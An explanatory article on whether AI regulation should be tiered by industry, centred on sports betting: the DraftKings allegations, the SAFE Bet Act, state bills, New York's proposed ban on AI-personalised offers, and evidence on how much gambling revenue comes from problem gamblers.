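# Should AI rules depend on how harmful the deploying industry is?

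## What it would mean to tier AI rules by industry

Governments can base the strictness of rules for artificial intelligence (AI) on what a system does, so that a program that ranks job applicants faces stricter rules than one that filters spam. They can also base it on the business of the company that uses the system, an approach several American lawmakers favour. A bookmaker would then face tighter limits on its AI than a supermarket, because gambling seriously harms some customers and groceries seldom do. Many countries already restrict advertising by tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies more tightly than advertising by other businesses. People disagree about whether it makes sense to extend that treatment to AI.

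The disagreement is sharpest over gambling, and it has grown since September 2026, when the New York Times published an investigation of DraftKings, one of the largest sports betting companies in the United States. According to Landes, in *DraftKings Allegedly Used AI to Target Bonus Bets*, the main allegation is that in 2023 the company had an algorithm that scored users by predicted losses to guide its bonus offers, but never finished a parallel tool for spotting problem gamblers. Later that month, Pearson and Alcantara (2026), in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, described how Pearson lost $10,000 while copying the habits of a compulsive bettor. The day after he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night, he received an email welcoming him to a "VIP Showcase". That is one reporter's experience, and a simple spending threshold could have picked him out as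 easily as a sophisticated model. DraftKings has since told three Democratic lawmakers that it does not target likely losers, though it withheld its loss and revenue figures, according to Tupikova (2026), in *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action in Massachusetts allege that it does, as Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* reports.

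Some people who follow the industry see no need for special rules on its AI. Edelstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Consequences*, attacked the SAFE Bet Act, a federal bill that would restrict sports betting companies' marketing and their AI, for fighting "yesterday's battles" while other businesses embrace the same technology. But he called some of its ideas on advertising "not so terrible", so a person can accept some limits on the industry's marketing and still see no reason for special limits on its AI. A different doubt comes from the harm-reduction side. *SAFE Bet Act inside the federal sports betting bill*, an article on a website about gambling harm, accepts that AI can make betting more addictive, but its main point is that online sportsbooks already take players' money very efficiently with primitive AI or none. If that is right, a strict AI rule could leave much of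 the harm in place.

### Who the rules would bind

Often one company develops an AI system and another uses it, so a rule has to specify whether it applies to one or both. The usual terms come from the European Union's AI Act (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A software firm that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and a betting company that buys and uses it is a deployer. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. Roles can change, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps those changes across the Act's six main categories of actor.

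When a bookmaker's promotions hurt people, the company in the harmful industry is the bookmaker, which deployed the promotion software. The vendor is in the software industry and may sell the same product to a shoe shop. A rule based on a company's industry must therefore either apply to the deployer or hold the vendor responsible for the industries its customers are in.

The Act's definition of an AI system sets another limit, because it covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A hand-written rule that sends a bonus to everyone who lost $500 last week arguably involves no inference, so an AI law might not cover it, even though the customer gets the same message as an AI system could send.

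An industry's *harm profile* describes how much harm its products do, to whom, and how much of its revenue depends on that harm. This is broader than "risk" in the AI Act, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, two companies might each have £100 million in yearly revenue and 10,000 customers harmed by using their product, but those customers might bring in £2 million at one company and £40 million at the other. Ending the harm would cost the first company 2% of its revenue and the second 40%. Any algorithm the second company tuned for revenue would also tend to end up targeting the harmed customers, even if nobody there intended it.

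A *horizontal regime* is one law that applies to AI in all industries, while a *sector-specific rule* applies only to companies in a named industry. *Transformative technologies (AI) challenges and principles of regulation* (2024) draws a comparison with privacy law, where the EU has an umbrella framework for personal data and the United States has relied more on separate rules for fields such as health care and finance, together with state laws.

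### Industry, use and practice

A tier is a level of regulation. The top tier may be a ban. The next may allow a system but impose heavy duties such as risk assessment, documentation and human oversight. A lower tier may only require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and the bottom tier may impose no duties. To use tiers, legislators need some feature by which to sort companies or systems.

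Under an *industry tier*, legislators would rank industries by how harmful they are and assign each a level, which would apply to all AI deployed in that industry, whatever the AI does. A *use tier* depends on what the system is for, whoever runs it. The EU's AI Act works mainly this way. Systems used for hiring or credit scoring, for example, are *high-risk*, which means the law permits them but attaches heavy duties. A *practice rule* forbids a technique, such as exploiting a known vulnerability, whatever the industry or use.

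### Five AI systems in one betting company

The differences are easier to see in a single company. Suppose a betting company runs five AI systems.

- System A picks which customer gets which bonus, and when. It produces *personalised offers*: promotions whose content, timing or recipient the company chooses from one customer's data. The algorithm in the DraftKings allegations is of this type.
- System B generates bets during a match, for instance on the next pitch in a baseball game. Bets of this sort go by quickly. In his test Pearson lost $50 on one pitch and then another $100 in five attempts to guess what a single batter would do.
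- System C flags customers whose play looks harmful. This is *harm detection*, the use of customer data to find such people in order to intervene. It can be a legal duty: Tupikova (2026), in *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory*, reports that the state now requires online operators to run ten automated triggers, with interventions in three phases.
- System D checks a customer's age from an image of the face. New York's gaming regulator has floated something close to it, a biometric check of bettors' identity meant to keep minors out, according to Biometric Update's *New York proposes biometric checks for sports betting apps*.
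- System E screens job applicants.

The vendor behind A also sells the product to a brewery for its loyalty app and to a supermarket. The table assumes an industry tier that covers gambling, a use tier that includes hiring but not promotions, and a practice rule against exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

| System | Industry tier | Use tier | Practice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bonuses, betting company | Yes | No | Only when it exploits someone |
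| B: bets during a match | Yes | No | Only when it exploits someone |
| C: flags harmful play | Yes | No | No |
| D: age check from a face | Yes | Depends on the list | No |
| E: screens job applicants | Yes | Yes | No |
| A's product at the brewery | Only if the tier includes alcohol | No | Only when it exploits someone |
| A's product at the supermarket | No | No | Only when it exploits someone |

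The industry tier covers all five of the betting company's systems but misses the supermarket. The five include C, which exists to protect customers, and E, which would rank applicants in the same way at a bank. A defender of the tier can answer that C needs scrutiny too, since a company that earns its money from heavy losers has a reason to set C's alarm thresholds too high. That seems a fair point about C, but it is hard to see how it applies to E.

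A and C are also more alike than they look in the table. Both start from the same betting records, and they differ in what the company does with the resulting score. If the score marks a customer as likely to lose heavily, the company can have a support worker call or offer a free bet, and an inspector who looks only at the model may not be able to tell which it does.

Under the use tier, the betting company, the brewery and the supermarket would have the same duties for E, the hiring tool. Whether the tier covers their other systems depends on which uses are listed and how carefully the list is drafted. D, for example, could count as a "biometric categorisation system" under the AI Act, which defines this as a system that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data, including facial images. But there is an exception for a system that is ancillary to another commercial service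 and strictly necessary for technical reasons, and a betting company would have a strong motive to argue that its age check fits. Legislators could also list personalised offers, in which case all three companies would have the same duties for A.

The practice rule regulates how a company behaves. If A sends a customer a free bet because his record suggests that he cannot stop gambling, the betting company has broken the rule. A supermarket also breaks it if its app promotes wine to a shopper because her record suggests that she cannot stop drinking. If A sends everyone a birthday discount, nobody has broken the rule. This rule has the widest reach across industries, which matters because companies in any trade can tailor their advertising and prices to a customer's profile and exploit that customer's biases, as *Transformative technologies (AI) challenges and principles of regulation* points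 out. It is also the hardest to enforce, because somebody has to establish that exploitation took place, usually from records that only the company holds.

Legislators can combine these approaches, and in gambling they generally do. In October 2026 the New York State Gaming Commission proposed two rules. One would bar companies from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers, and the other would require sportsbooks to identify at-risk bettors and check in with them (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). The ban would apply to every gambling licensee in the state (Tupikova, 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*). In the terms of the example, New York would forbid A, forbid B where it tailors bets to the individual, and require C. Neither rule covers hiring. The rules apply to one industry but also distinguish between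 uses of AI, which avoids the worst oddities of a pure industry tier.

The wording still has to be right. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2398* (2025), which applies only to sports betting licensees, would prohibit them from using AI to track an individual's wagers. Read literally, it would ban an AI version of C as well as A.

### The positions and the questions that divide them

Four positions have emerged. Some people want stricter AI rules for companies in addictive industries, above all gambling. Others want a single set of rules for all industries, on the EU's model, that depends mainly on how a system is used and little on the company's industry. Still others would leave AI to each industry's existing regulators. The British government chose this approach in 2024, when it asked those regulators to apply common principles within their own fields and planned no new AI regulator. *Massachusetts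 to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a small example from September 2026, when the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey its licensees' AI. The fourth position is to regulate addictive techniques wherever they appear, with rules that apply to game studios and social networks as much as to casinos.

These camps disagree partly about values, such as how far the state should protect adults from their own choices. But much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact and law.

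One open question is whether industry-specific marketing limits reduce harm. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling rules are the nearest precedent for an industry tier, and if they have achieved little, the case for copying them into AI law is much weaker. Governments have not settled this even for ordinary advertising. In November 2026 the British government rejected most of a House of Lords committee's proposals on gambling advertisements, including a ban, but agreed to close a gap in ministers' powers over online ads (Bjoerck, 2026, *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban*).

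Another question is whether such limits would survive in court. Advertising has some constitutional protection in the United States, and European courts ask whether a restriction goes further than its aim requires. A personalised offer is a form of advertising, so banning A in only one industry invites the same legal challenges as earlier marketing bans. Rules on C or E, which are not advertising, would raise different issues.

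The last question is whether anyone can measure an industry's harm and enforce the industry's boundary. The DraftKings reply to Congress suggests that harm is hard to measure, because companies are least eager to release the figures that would show how far they depend on customers who lose money. Boundaries are also hard to enforce. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that Uber is a transport service, while Airbnb, which also matches customers with sellers through an app, is an "information society service" and so escapes some of the duties of an estate agent. A company facing a stricter tier of AI rules for gambling would have the same incentive to argue that it belongs to another industry.

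## The case for stricter AI rules in addictive industries

Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko, who sponsor the SAFE Bet Act, are the best-known advocates of special rules for gambling companies' AI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Lawmakers push for federal sports betting safeguards*, at a public health conference in 2026 Blumenthal warned about real-time tracking and personalised promotions that target vulnerable users, and Tonko compared betting companies' tactics to the tobacco industry's.

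The argument has four steps. Companies in addictive industries earn much of their revenue from customers who are dependent on the product. A model that such a company trains to raise revenue will therefore target those customers with offers. The company also knows more about a customer's weakness than the customer does, so customers have difficulty protecting themselves. Finally, regulators would struggle to prove manipulation case by case, so they need a flat ban.

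### How much revenue comes from dependent customers

The highest estimates of problem gamblers' share of gambling revenue come from surveys. In a 2024 study for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services, researchers classified 1.8% of the state's adults as problem gamblers. They estimated that this group supplied 51.0% of sports betting revenue, 12.4% of lottery revenue and 21.5% of all legal gambling revenue. Another 4.9% of adults, whom they classed as at risk, supplied an estimated 49.1% of all legal gambling revenue. In Massachusetts, university researchers put the combined share of problem and at-risk gamblers at 90%, according to NHPR's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024).

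The Connecticut estimates depend on what people say they spend, and people remember their gambling badly. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) describes an Australian test in which 514 customers of a betting site reported how much they had won or lost there in the previous 30 days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. Forrest and McHale avoided this problem by using the records of 139,152 accounts with seven British operators. The 1% of customers who staked the most supplied 37.4% of net revenue and the top 5% supplied two-thirds, while the bottom half supplied about 0.5%.

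Account records have a different weakness. They do not show who has a gambling problem, because some heavy spenders are just rich. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a research review, describes a Finnish survey in which the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending, but only 29% of that group had a gambling problem.

Alcohol and tobacco revenue is concentrated too. *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?* (Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues, 2018) combines two national surveys to estimate how much money comes from people who drink more than the government advises. *The Epidemiology of DSM-5 Nicotine Use Disorder* (Chou and colleagues, 2016) uses interviews with 36,309 American adults and counts cigarettes instead of money.

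| Industry and place | Data | Group | Share of people | Share of revenue or consumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports betting, Connecticut | Survey, 2023 | Problem gamblers | 1.8% | 51.0% of revenue | Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services |
| All gambling, Finland | Survey, published 2022 | Problem gamblers | 2.8% | 18.8% of spending | *Gambling consumption and harm* |
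| Online gambling, Britain | Account records, year to June 2019 | Biggest stakers | 1% | 37.4% of net revenue | Forrest and McHale |
| Alcohol, England | Surveys, 2013–14 | Drinkers above guidelines | 25% | 68% of revenue | Bhattacharya and colleagues |
| Alcohol, England | Surveys, 2013–14 | Heaviest drinkers | 4% | 23% of revenue | Bhattacharya and colleagues |
| Cigarettes, United States | Survey, 2012–13 | Adults with nicotine use disorder | 20.0% | 89.6% of cigarettes | Chou and colleagues |

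These groups differ in how dependent they are. The British guideline is 14 units of alcohol a week, or about six pints of beer, according to The Conversation's *Drinking responsibly is bad news for the alcohol industry*. Plenty of people drink more than that without being addicted. A diagnosis of nicotine use disorder requires only two of eleven symptoms. Under an older, narrower definition, 12.8% of American adults were dependent on nicotine and smoked 57.5% of the cigarettes, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*. So the claim about revenue looks strong for cigarettes, fairly strong for sports betting, and much weaker for lotteries and most drinking.

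### How a model picks out heavy losers

System A, the invented betting company's bonus picker, could use a common design that marketers call uplift modelling, which estimates how much money each offer would bring in.

The company starts with records of past promotions, ideally ones that it sent to a random half of its customers. With these it trains a model to predict two things about each customer: the chance of a deposit this month with an offer, and the chance without one. The difference is the effect of the offer, which may be close to zero for someone who would have deposited anyway. The program multiplies that difference by the amount the company expects the customer to lose after depositing, and then subtracts the cost of the bonus:

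value of offer = (chance with offer − chance without offer) × expected loss − cost of offer

The company sends the offer to every customer for whom the value is above zero.

In an invented example, a betting company has 1,000 customers. In a month when they deposit, 50 of them lose £2,000 each and the other 950 lose £20 each. An offer costs the company £5 and raises any customer's chance of depositing by 10 percentage points. The offer is worth 0.10 × £2,000 − £5 = £195 for each heavy loser and 0.10 × £20 − £5 = −£3 for each of the others, so the company sends it only to the 50 heavy losers. That earns the company £9,750, whereas sending the offer to all 1,000 customers would earn £6,900.

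The staff who wrote the formula may never have thought about addiction, and the formula has no term for it. They wrote the formula to raise revenue, and 84% of this company's revenue comes from 5% of its customers.

Compulsive gamblers can be profitable targets for a bonus even if they would probably bet without it, because they lose so much more than other customers. The offer pays for itself if it raises the chance of a deposit by 0.25 percentage points for a customer who loses £2,000, compared with 25 points for one who loses £20.

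The example also shows two weaknesses in the argument. The formula selects people who lose a lot, and if the Finnish figures apply here, many of them will not have a gambling problem. The formula also does not need AI, since a clerk could sort the customers by last month's losses and send the bonus to the top 50. A trained model could do more than the clerk if it could use people's first few bets to predict who will later lose heavily, or predict the hour at which each person is most likely to give in. That seems plausible, and it is the main reason to worry about AI in particular.

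A company could also change the formula to subtract an amount for likely harm, or to exclude any customer flagged by system C, its harm-detection system. Some British operators pulled back from their heaviest customers after the regulator imposed £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, typically for failing to check on people who were losing large sums. One large operator cut the share of its income from high spenders from 19% to 5% in three years, according to regulator figures cited by Forrest and McHale. Operators reported that pulling back reduced their revenue by about 16%, so few companies are likely to do it without pressure.

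### Whether the offers cause harm

All this assumes that offers lead people to bet when they otherwise would not. The best evidence is an Australian experiment, published in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) and first reported in a government-funded study, *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024). The two publications therefore count as one piece of evidence.

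The researchers enrolled 400 regular bettors on sport and racing who said they were willing to stop receiving direct marketing. They randomly assigned about 60% to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and phone calls from every betting company where they had an account, and to send proof. The others carried on as usual. In August 2023 both groups answered a survey every 48 hours for two weeks.

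| Outcome | Opted out (96 people) | Carried on (131 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 9.6 | 12.5 | 23% fewer |
| Money spent over two weeks | A$113.40 | A$185.50 | 39% less |
| Harms reported per survey, out of ten | 0.25 | 0.77 | 67% fewer |

These effects are large for such a small change, and there are reasons to doubt their size. The researchers dropped 151 people who were supposed to opt out but sent no proof, more than half of that group. Those who contacted every bookmaker and forwarded the confirmations were probably better organised, or keener to cut down, than those who did not. Dropping the latter from only one group undoes much of the benefit of random assignment. The remaining groups were similar in age, sex and severity of gambling problems, but the researchers did not measure motivation. Some people may also have treated the exercise as a break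 from betting. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance, and the gap in the number of bets narrowed during the fortnight. The finding that direct marketing increases betting is therefore more credible than the finding that it triples the harm.

Other studies have found links in the same direction. *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet*, a review, describes a 2018 Australian study in which 98 sports bettors and 104 racing bettors kept diaries for a week. Those who received more messages were more likely to intend to bet, and texts were associated with higher spending. According to another review, *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, people harmed by gambling are more likely than others to report that direct marketing led them to spend more than they had planned. But these are correlations. If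 companies already send more messages to heavy bettors, as system A would, messages and betting will rise together even if the messages have no effect.

Gambling marketing has also reached people in trouble. Rockloff and colleagues cite research in which people with a current or past gambling disorder described offers that arrived several times a day, seemed tailored to them and were hard to avoid while they were trying to stop. *SAFE Bet Act inside the federal sports betting bill* reports that many online sportsbooks in the United States have sent marketing to people who had signed up to exclude themselves from betting. The disputed allegations about DraftKings' bonus algorithm most closely resemble the worked example.

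Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of AI. The Australian bettors who carried on as usual received whatever their bookmakers normally sent, and the experiment did not compare personalised offers with uniform ones. Marketing to people on an exclusion list could result from a badly kept database. Decent evidence supports restricting direct marketing by gambling companies, but it would apply equally to companies that don't use AI.

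### What the company knows

The betting site had a record of the results that the Australian customers misremembered. The company could also see when they bet, how soon they deposited again after a loss and which offers had brought them back. Forrest and McHale note that algorithms may be able to use data like these to identify, reasonably reliably, customers who are probably being harmed. Bettors know much less about the company. Timothy Fong, who co-directs the gambling studies programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Edelstein that consumers have "absolutely zero idea" how companies make the betting markets they see.

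Still, a company generally cannot see what a customer loses on other sites, and it may not know what the customer earns. A loss of £2,000 can be trivial for one person and ruinous for another.

Fong favours transparency, for example a label on bets that AI created. A label might help someone who doesn't know how a sportsbook works, but many people with a gambling problem know they have one. It would do little for a person who is trying to quit and gets a free bet at eleven at night, because that person already understands what the offer is for. Whether someone prefers disclosure or a ban will therefore depend on whether they think the main problem is ignorance or loss of control.

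### Why a ban may be easier to enforce

Suppose a regulator suspects the company in the worked example of exploiting addicts, which a practice rule would forbid. The company would truthfully reply that its program ranked customers by expected value and had no information about anyone's mental health. The regulator would then need evidence about the condition of individual customers to enforce the rule over a £5 bonus.

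A ban on personalised offers is much easier to check. An inspector could open 20 accounts, bet heavily on some and lightly on others, and compare the emails. Britain already has some flat rules like this. Its Gambling Commission has banned offers that require customers to take part in two or more types of gambling, and has limited how many times customers can be required to re-stake a bonus before withdrawing winnings. Anyone can check whether an offer complies by reading its terms.

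Chris Reynolds, whose company Epoxy.ai helps sportsbooks personalise what they show customers, asked Edelstein how anyone would audit a ban on AI in gambling. An auditor would have to look inside the software and decide whether it counts as AI. If lawmakers instead banned personalised offers, whatever technology produced them, the auditor would only have to check who received which offers. So the enforcement argument that supporters often use to defend AI bans supports a broader rule on marketing instead.

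That rule would also have loopholes. A company could offer every customer £10 for depositing £500 this week, and in the worked example only the heavy losers would be likely to accept. Lawmakers would therefore need to limit the terms of bonuses as well as their targeting. A strict ban could also backfire. Withholding a bonus from a customer with a gambling problem means using personal data to choose who gets one, so unless the law made an exception, the company might have to send bonuses to people it was trying to protect.

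### Why single out sportsbooks?

Edelstein complains that nobody is asking retailers, brewers or fast-food chains to give up AI in their marketing. Fong, who does not speak for the industry, also doubts that lawmakers can simply take away a tool that every other American business can use.

Supporters of special rules can point to how concentrated gambling revenue is, but this does not settle the matter, because other industries also depend heavily on their biggest customers. Forrest and McHale note that the top fifth of customers supplied 67% of turnover on average across 339 American companies, compared with 89% of net revenue in their own gambling data. The difference is real but seems more one of degree than of kind. Spending on some other products is closer to gambling's level of concentration. In *Heavy spenders in digital games* (2026), a study of adolescents, 10% of the players who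 paid for anything made 61.4% of the in-game spending.

A more convincing reply is that gambling companies have fewer ways to grow than brewers do. Forrest and McHale point out that a brewer can persuade moderate drinkers to switch to a more expensive beer. Gambling companies have no real equivalent, because the odds define a bet and extra revenue has to come from larger stakes. An online bookmaker also records every bet a customer places with it, while a brewer sells much of its beer through pubs and shops and may never learn who drank it.

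The comparison with brewers is still awkward for anyone who wants rules for gambling alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that alcohol revenue could fall by 38%, or £13 billion, if everyone in England drank within the guidelines. Alcohol advertisers have also openly targeted heavy drinkers. *Recruiting the "Heavy-Using Loyalists of Tomorrow"*, an analysis of advertising industry case studies, quotes one from 2004 which concluded that Miller Lite "had to attract these young heavy drinkers" to become a large and profitable brand. Another, for Stella Artois, used the category "Headbangers" for drinkers who chose the lager for its strength.

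A law built on harm profiles should therefore cover brewers once they hold detailed data on individual drinkers, which a loyalty app would give them. Lawmakers can reasonably start with gambling, since online bookmakers already have such data, but they should be ready to say what would bring another industry under the stricter rules.

### Adult choice and illegal sites

Some people who bet heavily can afford it and enjoy it, and some treat bonuses as a bargain. A ban on personalised offers would take something away from them, but it would not stop anyone from betting. In the worked example, the wealthy high roller would lose a £5 bonus, and the 950 light bettors would lose nothing because the company never sent them the offer. Freedom of choice is also a reason for a ban, because offers make it harder for people who are trying to stop gambling to stick to that choice. As a compromise, Rockloff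 and colleagues suggest that companies could send direct marketing only to customers who had asked for it. Bargain hunters could then still get offers, though compulsive gamblers may ask for them too.

The industry's other main objection is that strict rules push customers towards illegal operators. *SAFE Bet Act inside the federal sports betting bill* reports that the American Gaming Association, which lobbies for casinos, responded to the bill by arguing that licensed companies protect people from illegal offshore websites, and that critics widely dispute the association's estimate of the offshore market's size. Forrest and McHale also see a risk that heavy spenders will move to unlicensed sites in response to loss limits or intrusive checks on their finances. Banning personalised offers is milder than either measure, because customers could still bet as much as they liked with the same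 company.

Some gamblers might still leave licensed companies for better bonuses elsewhere. Journal of Cyber Policy's *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue*, a reposted press release that deserves some caution, argues that illegal operators in Britain get nearly all their revenue from children and people who have excluded themselves from licensed sites. It says this is because illegal operators cannot consistently beat licensed ones on price, product or promotion. If that is true, promotions help keep ordinary customers with licensed companies, and restricting them could push some customers to illegal operators. The risk should be smaller if companies can still advertise the same bonus to everybody.

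## Bills and rules that single out gambling companies' AI

The enforcement argument supports a rule on personalised offers, whatever technology produces them, but most lawmakers who have addressed the subject have written rules about AI. Their texts are short enough to examine word by word.

### The SAFE Bet Act

The best-known clause is Section 103(b)(6)(G) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Bet Act of 2025* (2025), which would stop sports betting operators from using AI to "track the sports wagers of an individual", to "create an offer or promotion targeting a specific individual" or to "create a gambling product, such as a microbet". Microbets are bets on events within a match, such as the single pitches on which Pearson lost money.

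The AI clause would apply to bookmakers through state rules. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* that Congress may regulate sports betting directly but may not order states to keep it illegal. The bill would therefore make it a violation of federal law to accept almost any sports bet, but exempt operators in states that run an approved programme. A state would apply to the Attorney General, who would have 180 days to decide, and an approval would last three years. To be approved, a state would need rules that meet a long list of standards, including the AI clause.

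An operator that used AI in a forbidden way would then be breaking state law and might lose the federal exemption, which covers only bets accepted "in accordance with State law". Without the exemption, the penalty for each bet is up to $10,000 or three times the stake, whichever is more.

The bill defines "microbet", "proposition bet" and "official", but it does not define AI or refer to the definition in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Each state could write its own definition or leave the question to its courts. The AI clause also has no exception for harm detection.

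The rest of the bill already forbids much of what the AI clause covers. Another standard bans all betting on a match once it has started, so system B, which generates bets during play, would be useless whether or not it used AI. Others ban bonuses for customers whose balance is near zero, and any compensation connected to a customer's deposits, bets or losses. The compensation ban would stop system A's bonuses without anyone having to inspect the software. The AI clause adds bans on tracking, on AI-made bets placed before a match, and on offers tailored to something other than gambling, such as a customer's favourite team.

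### Bills in Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 2398, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2025, has the same three bans in almost the same words. It also defines a microbet but not AI, and it makes no exception for harm detection. The important difference is that it contains only these bans, with no limits on VIP schemes or bonuses. A bookmaker could therefore keep sending the same offers if it went back to picking customers with a spreadsheet.

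A narrower bill in the New York Assembly would forbid mobile sportsbooks to use AI to track a bettor's habits or create personalised promotions, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08916* (2025). It would not restrict AI-made bets. The bill was in committee in January 2026.

### How Connecticut's clause disappeared

In March 2026 the Connecticut legislature's General Law Committee voted 18 to 2 for House Bill 5229, which contained such a clause, but the clause did not become law. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5229* (2026) describes a version with the three familiar bans and one improvement, an exception that would have let sports betting platforms use AI to track a person's bets "to identify problem gamblers".

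The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Gaming* (2026) contains no AI clause, although some trade reports said it restricts AI. The governor approved the bill on 19 May 2026 as Public Act 26-53.

Neither document explains why legislators removed the AI clause, but they also dropped several other provisions in the committee version. These would have stopped companies from cancelling a customer's withdrawal except in a few cases, such as fraud checks, and from advertising directly to customers waiting for a withdrawal. They would also have required monthly statements of each customer's wins and losses, and banned off-track betting on dog races held outside the state. The final Act requires a telephone helpline, restricts advertising at universities, tightens location checks for some games, changes how the state tests lottery games and orders a study of prediction markets, where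 people trade contracts on future events. Legislators seem to have cut most of what would have cost the companies money, and the AI clause may have been part of that broader cut. This is a guess, and the documents are equally consistent with a specific objection to the AI clause.

Connecticut has some relevant rules that don't mention AI. Companies may not market directly to people who have excluded themselves from gambling, and every targeted email or text must include a one-click unsubscribe link. The link lets any bettor opt out, as Rockloff and colleagues asked their Australian volunteers to do.

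The abandoned clause applied to sports betting platforms but not to online casino games or fantasy contests, which the two tribes that offer sports betting in Connecticut can offer under the same licence. A company could have kept an AI system that sent casino bonuses to people who had just lost money on football. The SAFE Bet Act has a similar gap. Its definition of sports betting leaves out anything that a 2006 federal law on internet gambling excludes from its definition of a bet, including many fantasy contests and trades on federally regulated commodity exchanges. The bill therefore probably would not cover sports contracts on prediction markets.

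### New York's regulator takes a different route

New York's Gaming Commission has gone further than the legislature. The project began with Governor Kathy Hochul's 2026 agenda. SportsLine's *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul's 2026 agenda includes several responsible gaming initiatives* describes the aim as limiting AI services that exploit people's habits and keep them gambling "beyond their intended limit". This sounds like a practice rule because it depends on exploitation.

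The drafts that followed in March were stricter. 100 Percent Bronx's *Keeping New Yorkers Safe* (2026), a blog's copy of the governor's press release, describes a ban on using AI to offer any customer personalised promotions, or to suggest bets or amounts to bet, with no need to prove exploitation. The ban would cover all the commission's licensees and franchisees, and Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets* lists land-based casinos and horse-racing operators among them. Companies could still use AI to look for signs of problem gambling, according to the same report.

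The drafts also borrowed New Jersey's system for finding customers at risk. They set out eleven specific triggers, of which these are examples:

- depositing more than $10,000 in 24 hours, or more than $100,000 in 90 days
- opening the self-exclusion page three or more times in 30 days without finishing the process
- cancelling withdrawals three times in ten days
- spending at least 50% more time logged in than in the previous two weeks
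- finishing two or more sessions in a week with less than $1 left in the account

Companies and the commission could each add triggers. A trigger would lead to one of three responses. In the first phase, the company sends information about limits and self-exclusion. In the second, the customer must watch a video about gambling harm before betting again. In the third, the company suspends the account until a designated member of staff has spoken to the customer, and closes it if that person concludes the customer shows signs of problem gambling. Companies would also have to keep a list of at-risk customers and make sure they get no direct advertising.

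That last duty would keep a strict ban on personalised offers from forcing companies to send bonuses to people in trouble.

On 9 October 2026 the commission formally proposed both ideas. Its chair, Brian O'Dwyer, told Pearson that if the industry does not deal with the problem, the commission will, and "they may not like the solution that we come up with". New York ordinarily allows at least 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so this one could not take effect before December.

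The trigger rule may change less than it seems to. DraftKings has said it already follows the New Jersey thresholds, and Pearson still got his invitation to the VIP event. New Jersey operators were using the triggers before October, when the state wrote them into regulation and, as Tupikova reports, softened its earlier draft. Making such a system compulsory is useful because it lets a regulator punish operators that don't comply, but it doesn't make the thresholds better at finding people in trouble.

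Other states are doing less or trying something simpler. Maine has no rule on AI in gambling, and its draft code for online casinos would not add one, according to *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026). *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Ohio's regulators have proposed limits on when betting apps can send ads to customers who have signed up for responsible-gambling tools. The Ohio proposal needs no definition of AI and no model of who is vulnerable, because these customers have identified themselves, but it would miss anyone who has not signed up.

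### The five systems under each measure

The table assumes that all the betting company's systems use AI.

| Measure | A: personalised bonuses | B: bets during a match | C: harm detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Bet Act | Bans it | Bans it, even without AI | Bans it if it tracks bets |
| Illinois SB 2398 | Bans it | Bans it | Bans it if it tracks bets |
| New York Assembly bill | Bans it | Does not cover it | Probably bans it |
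| Connecticut, committee version | Bans it | Bans it | Allows it |
| Connecticut, final Act | Allows it, but not for self-excluded customers | Allows it | Allows it |
| New York Gaming Commission | Bans it | Bans it if it suggests bets to an individual | Allows it, and requires fixed triggers |

None of the AI clauses covers D, the age check, or E, the system that screens job applicants. The New York drafts of March would even have required a system similar to D, by making bettors prove their identity with biometric data before placing a bet. So none of these measures is a pure industry tier, and the objection that such a tier covers harmless systems is weaker against them, except in the case of C.

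### What counts as AI

Suppose the company could run system A in three ways. It could use a neural network trained on millions of bets, or logistic regression, a decades-old statistical formula that an analyst can fit on a laptop. Or a manager could write a simple rule, such as giving a free bet to anyone who lost more than $500 last week.

The bills clearly cover the neural network and almost certainly don't cover the manager. Whether they cover the regression depends on the meaning of "artificial intelligence", which neither the SAFE Bet Act nor the Illinois bill defines. The regression would probably count under the existing federal definition, since it makes predictions. But defining the term would still leave a gap. The company could fit the regression once, notice that the most profitable targets are customers who lost more than $400 and then stayed away for two days, and tell its staff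 to send those people a bonus every Friday. The company would have used a model to find the rule, but not to send the offers.

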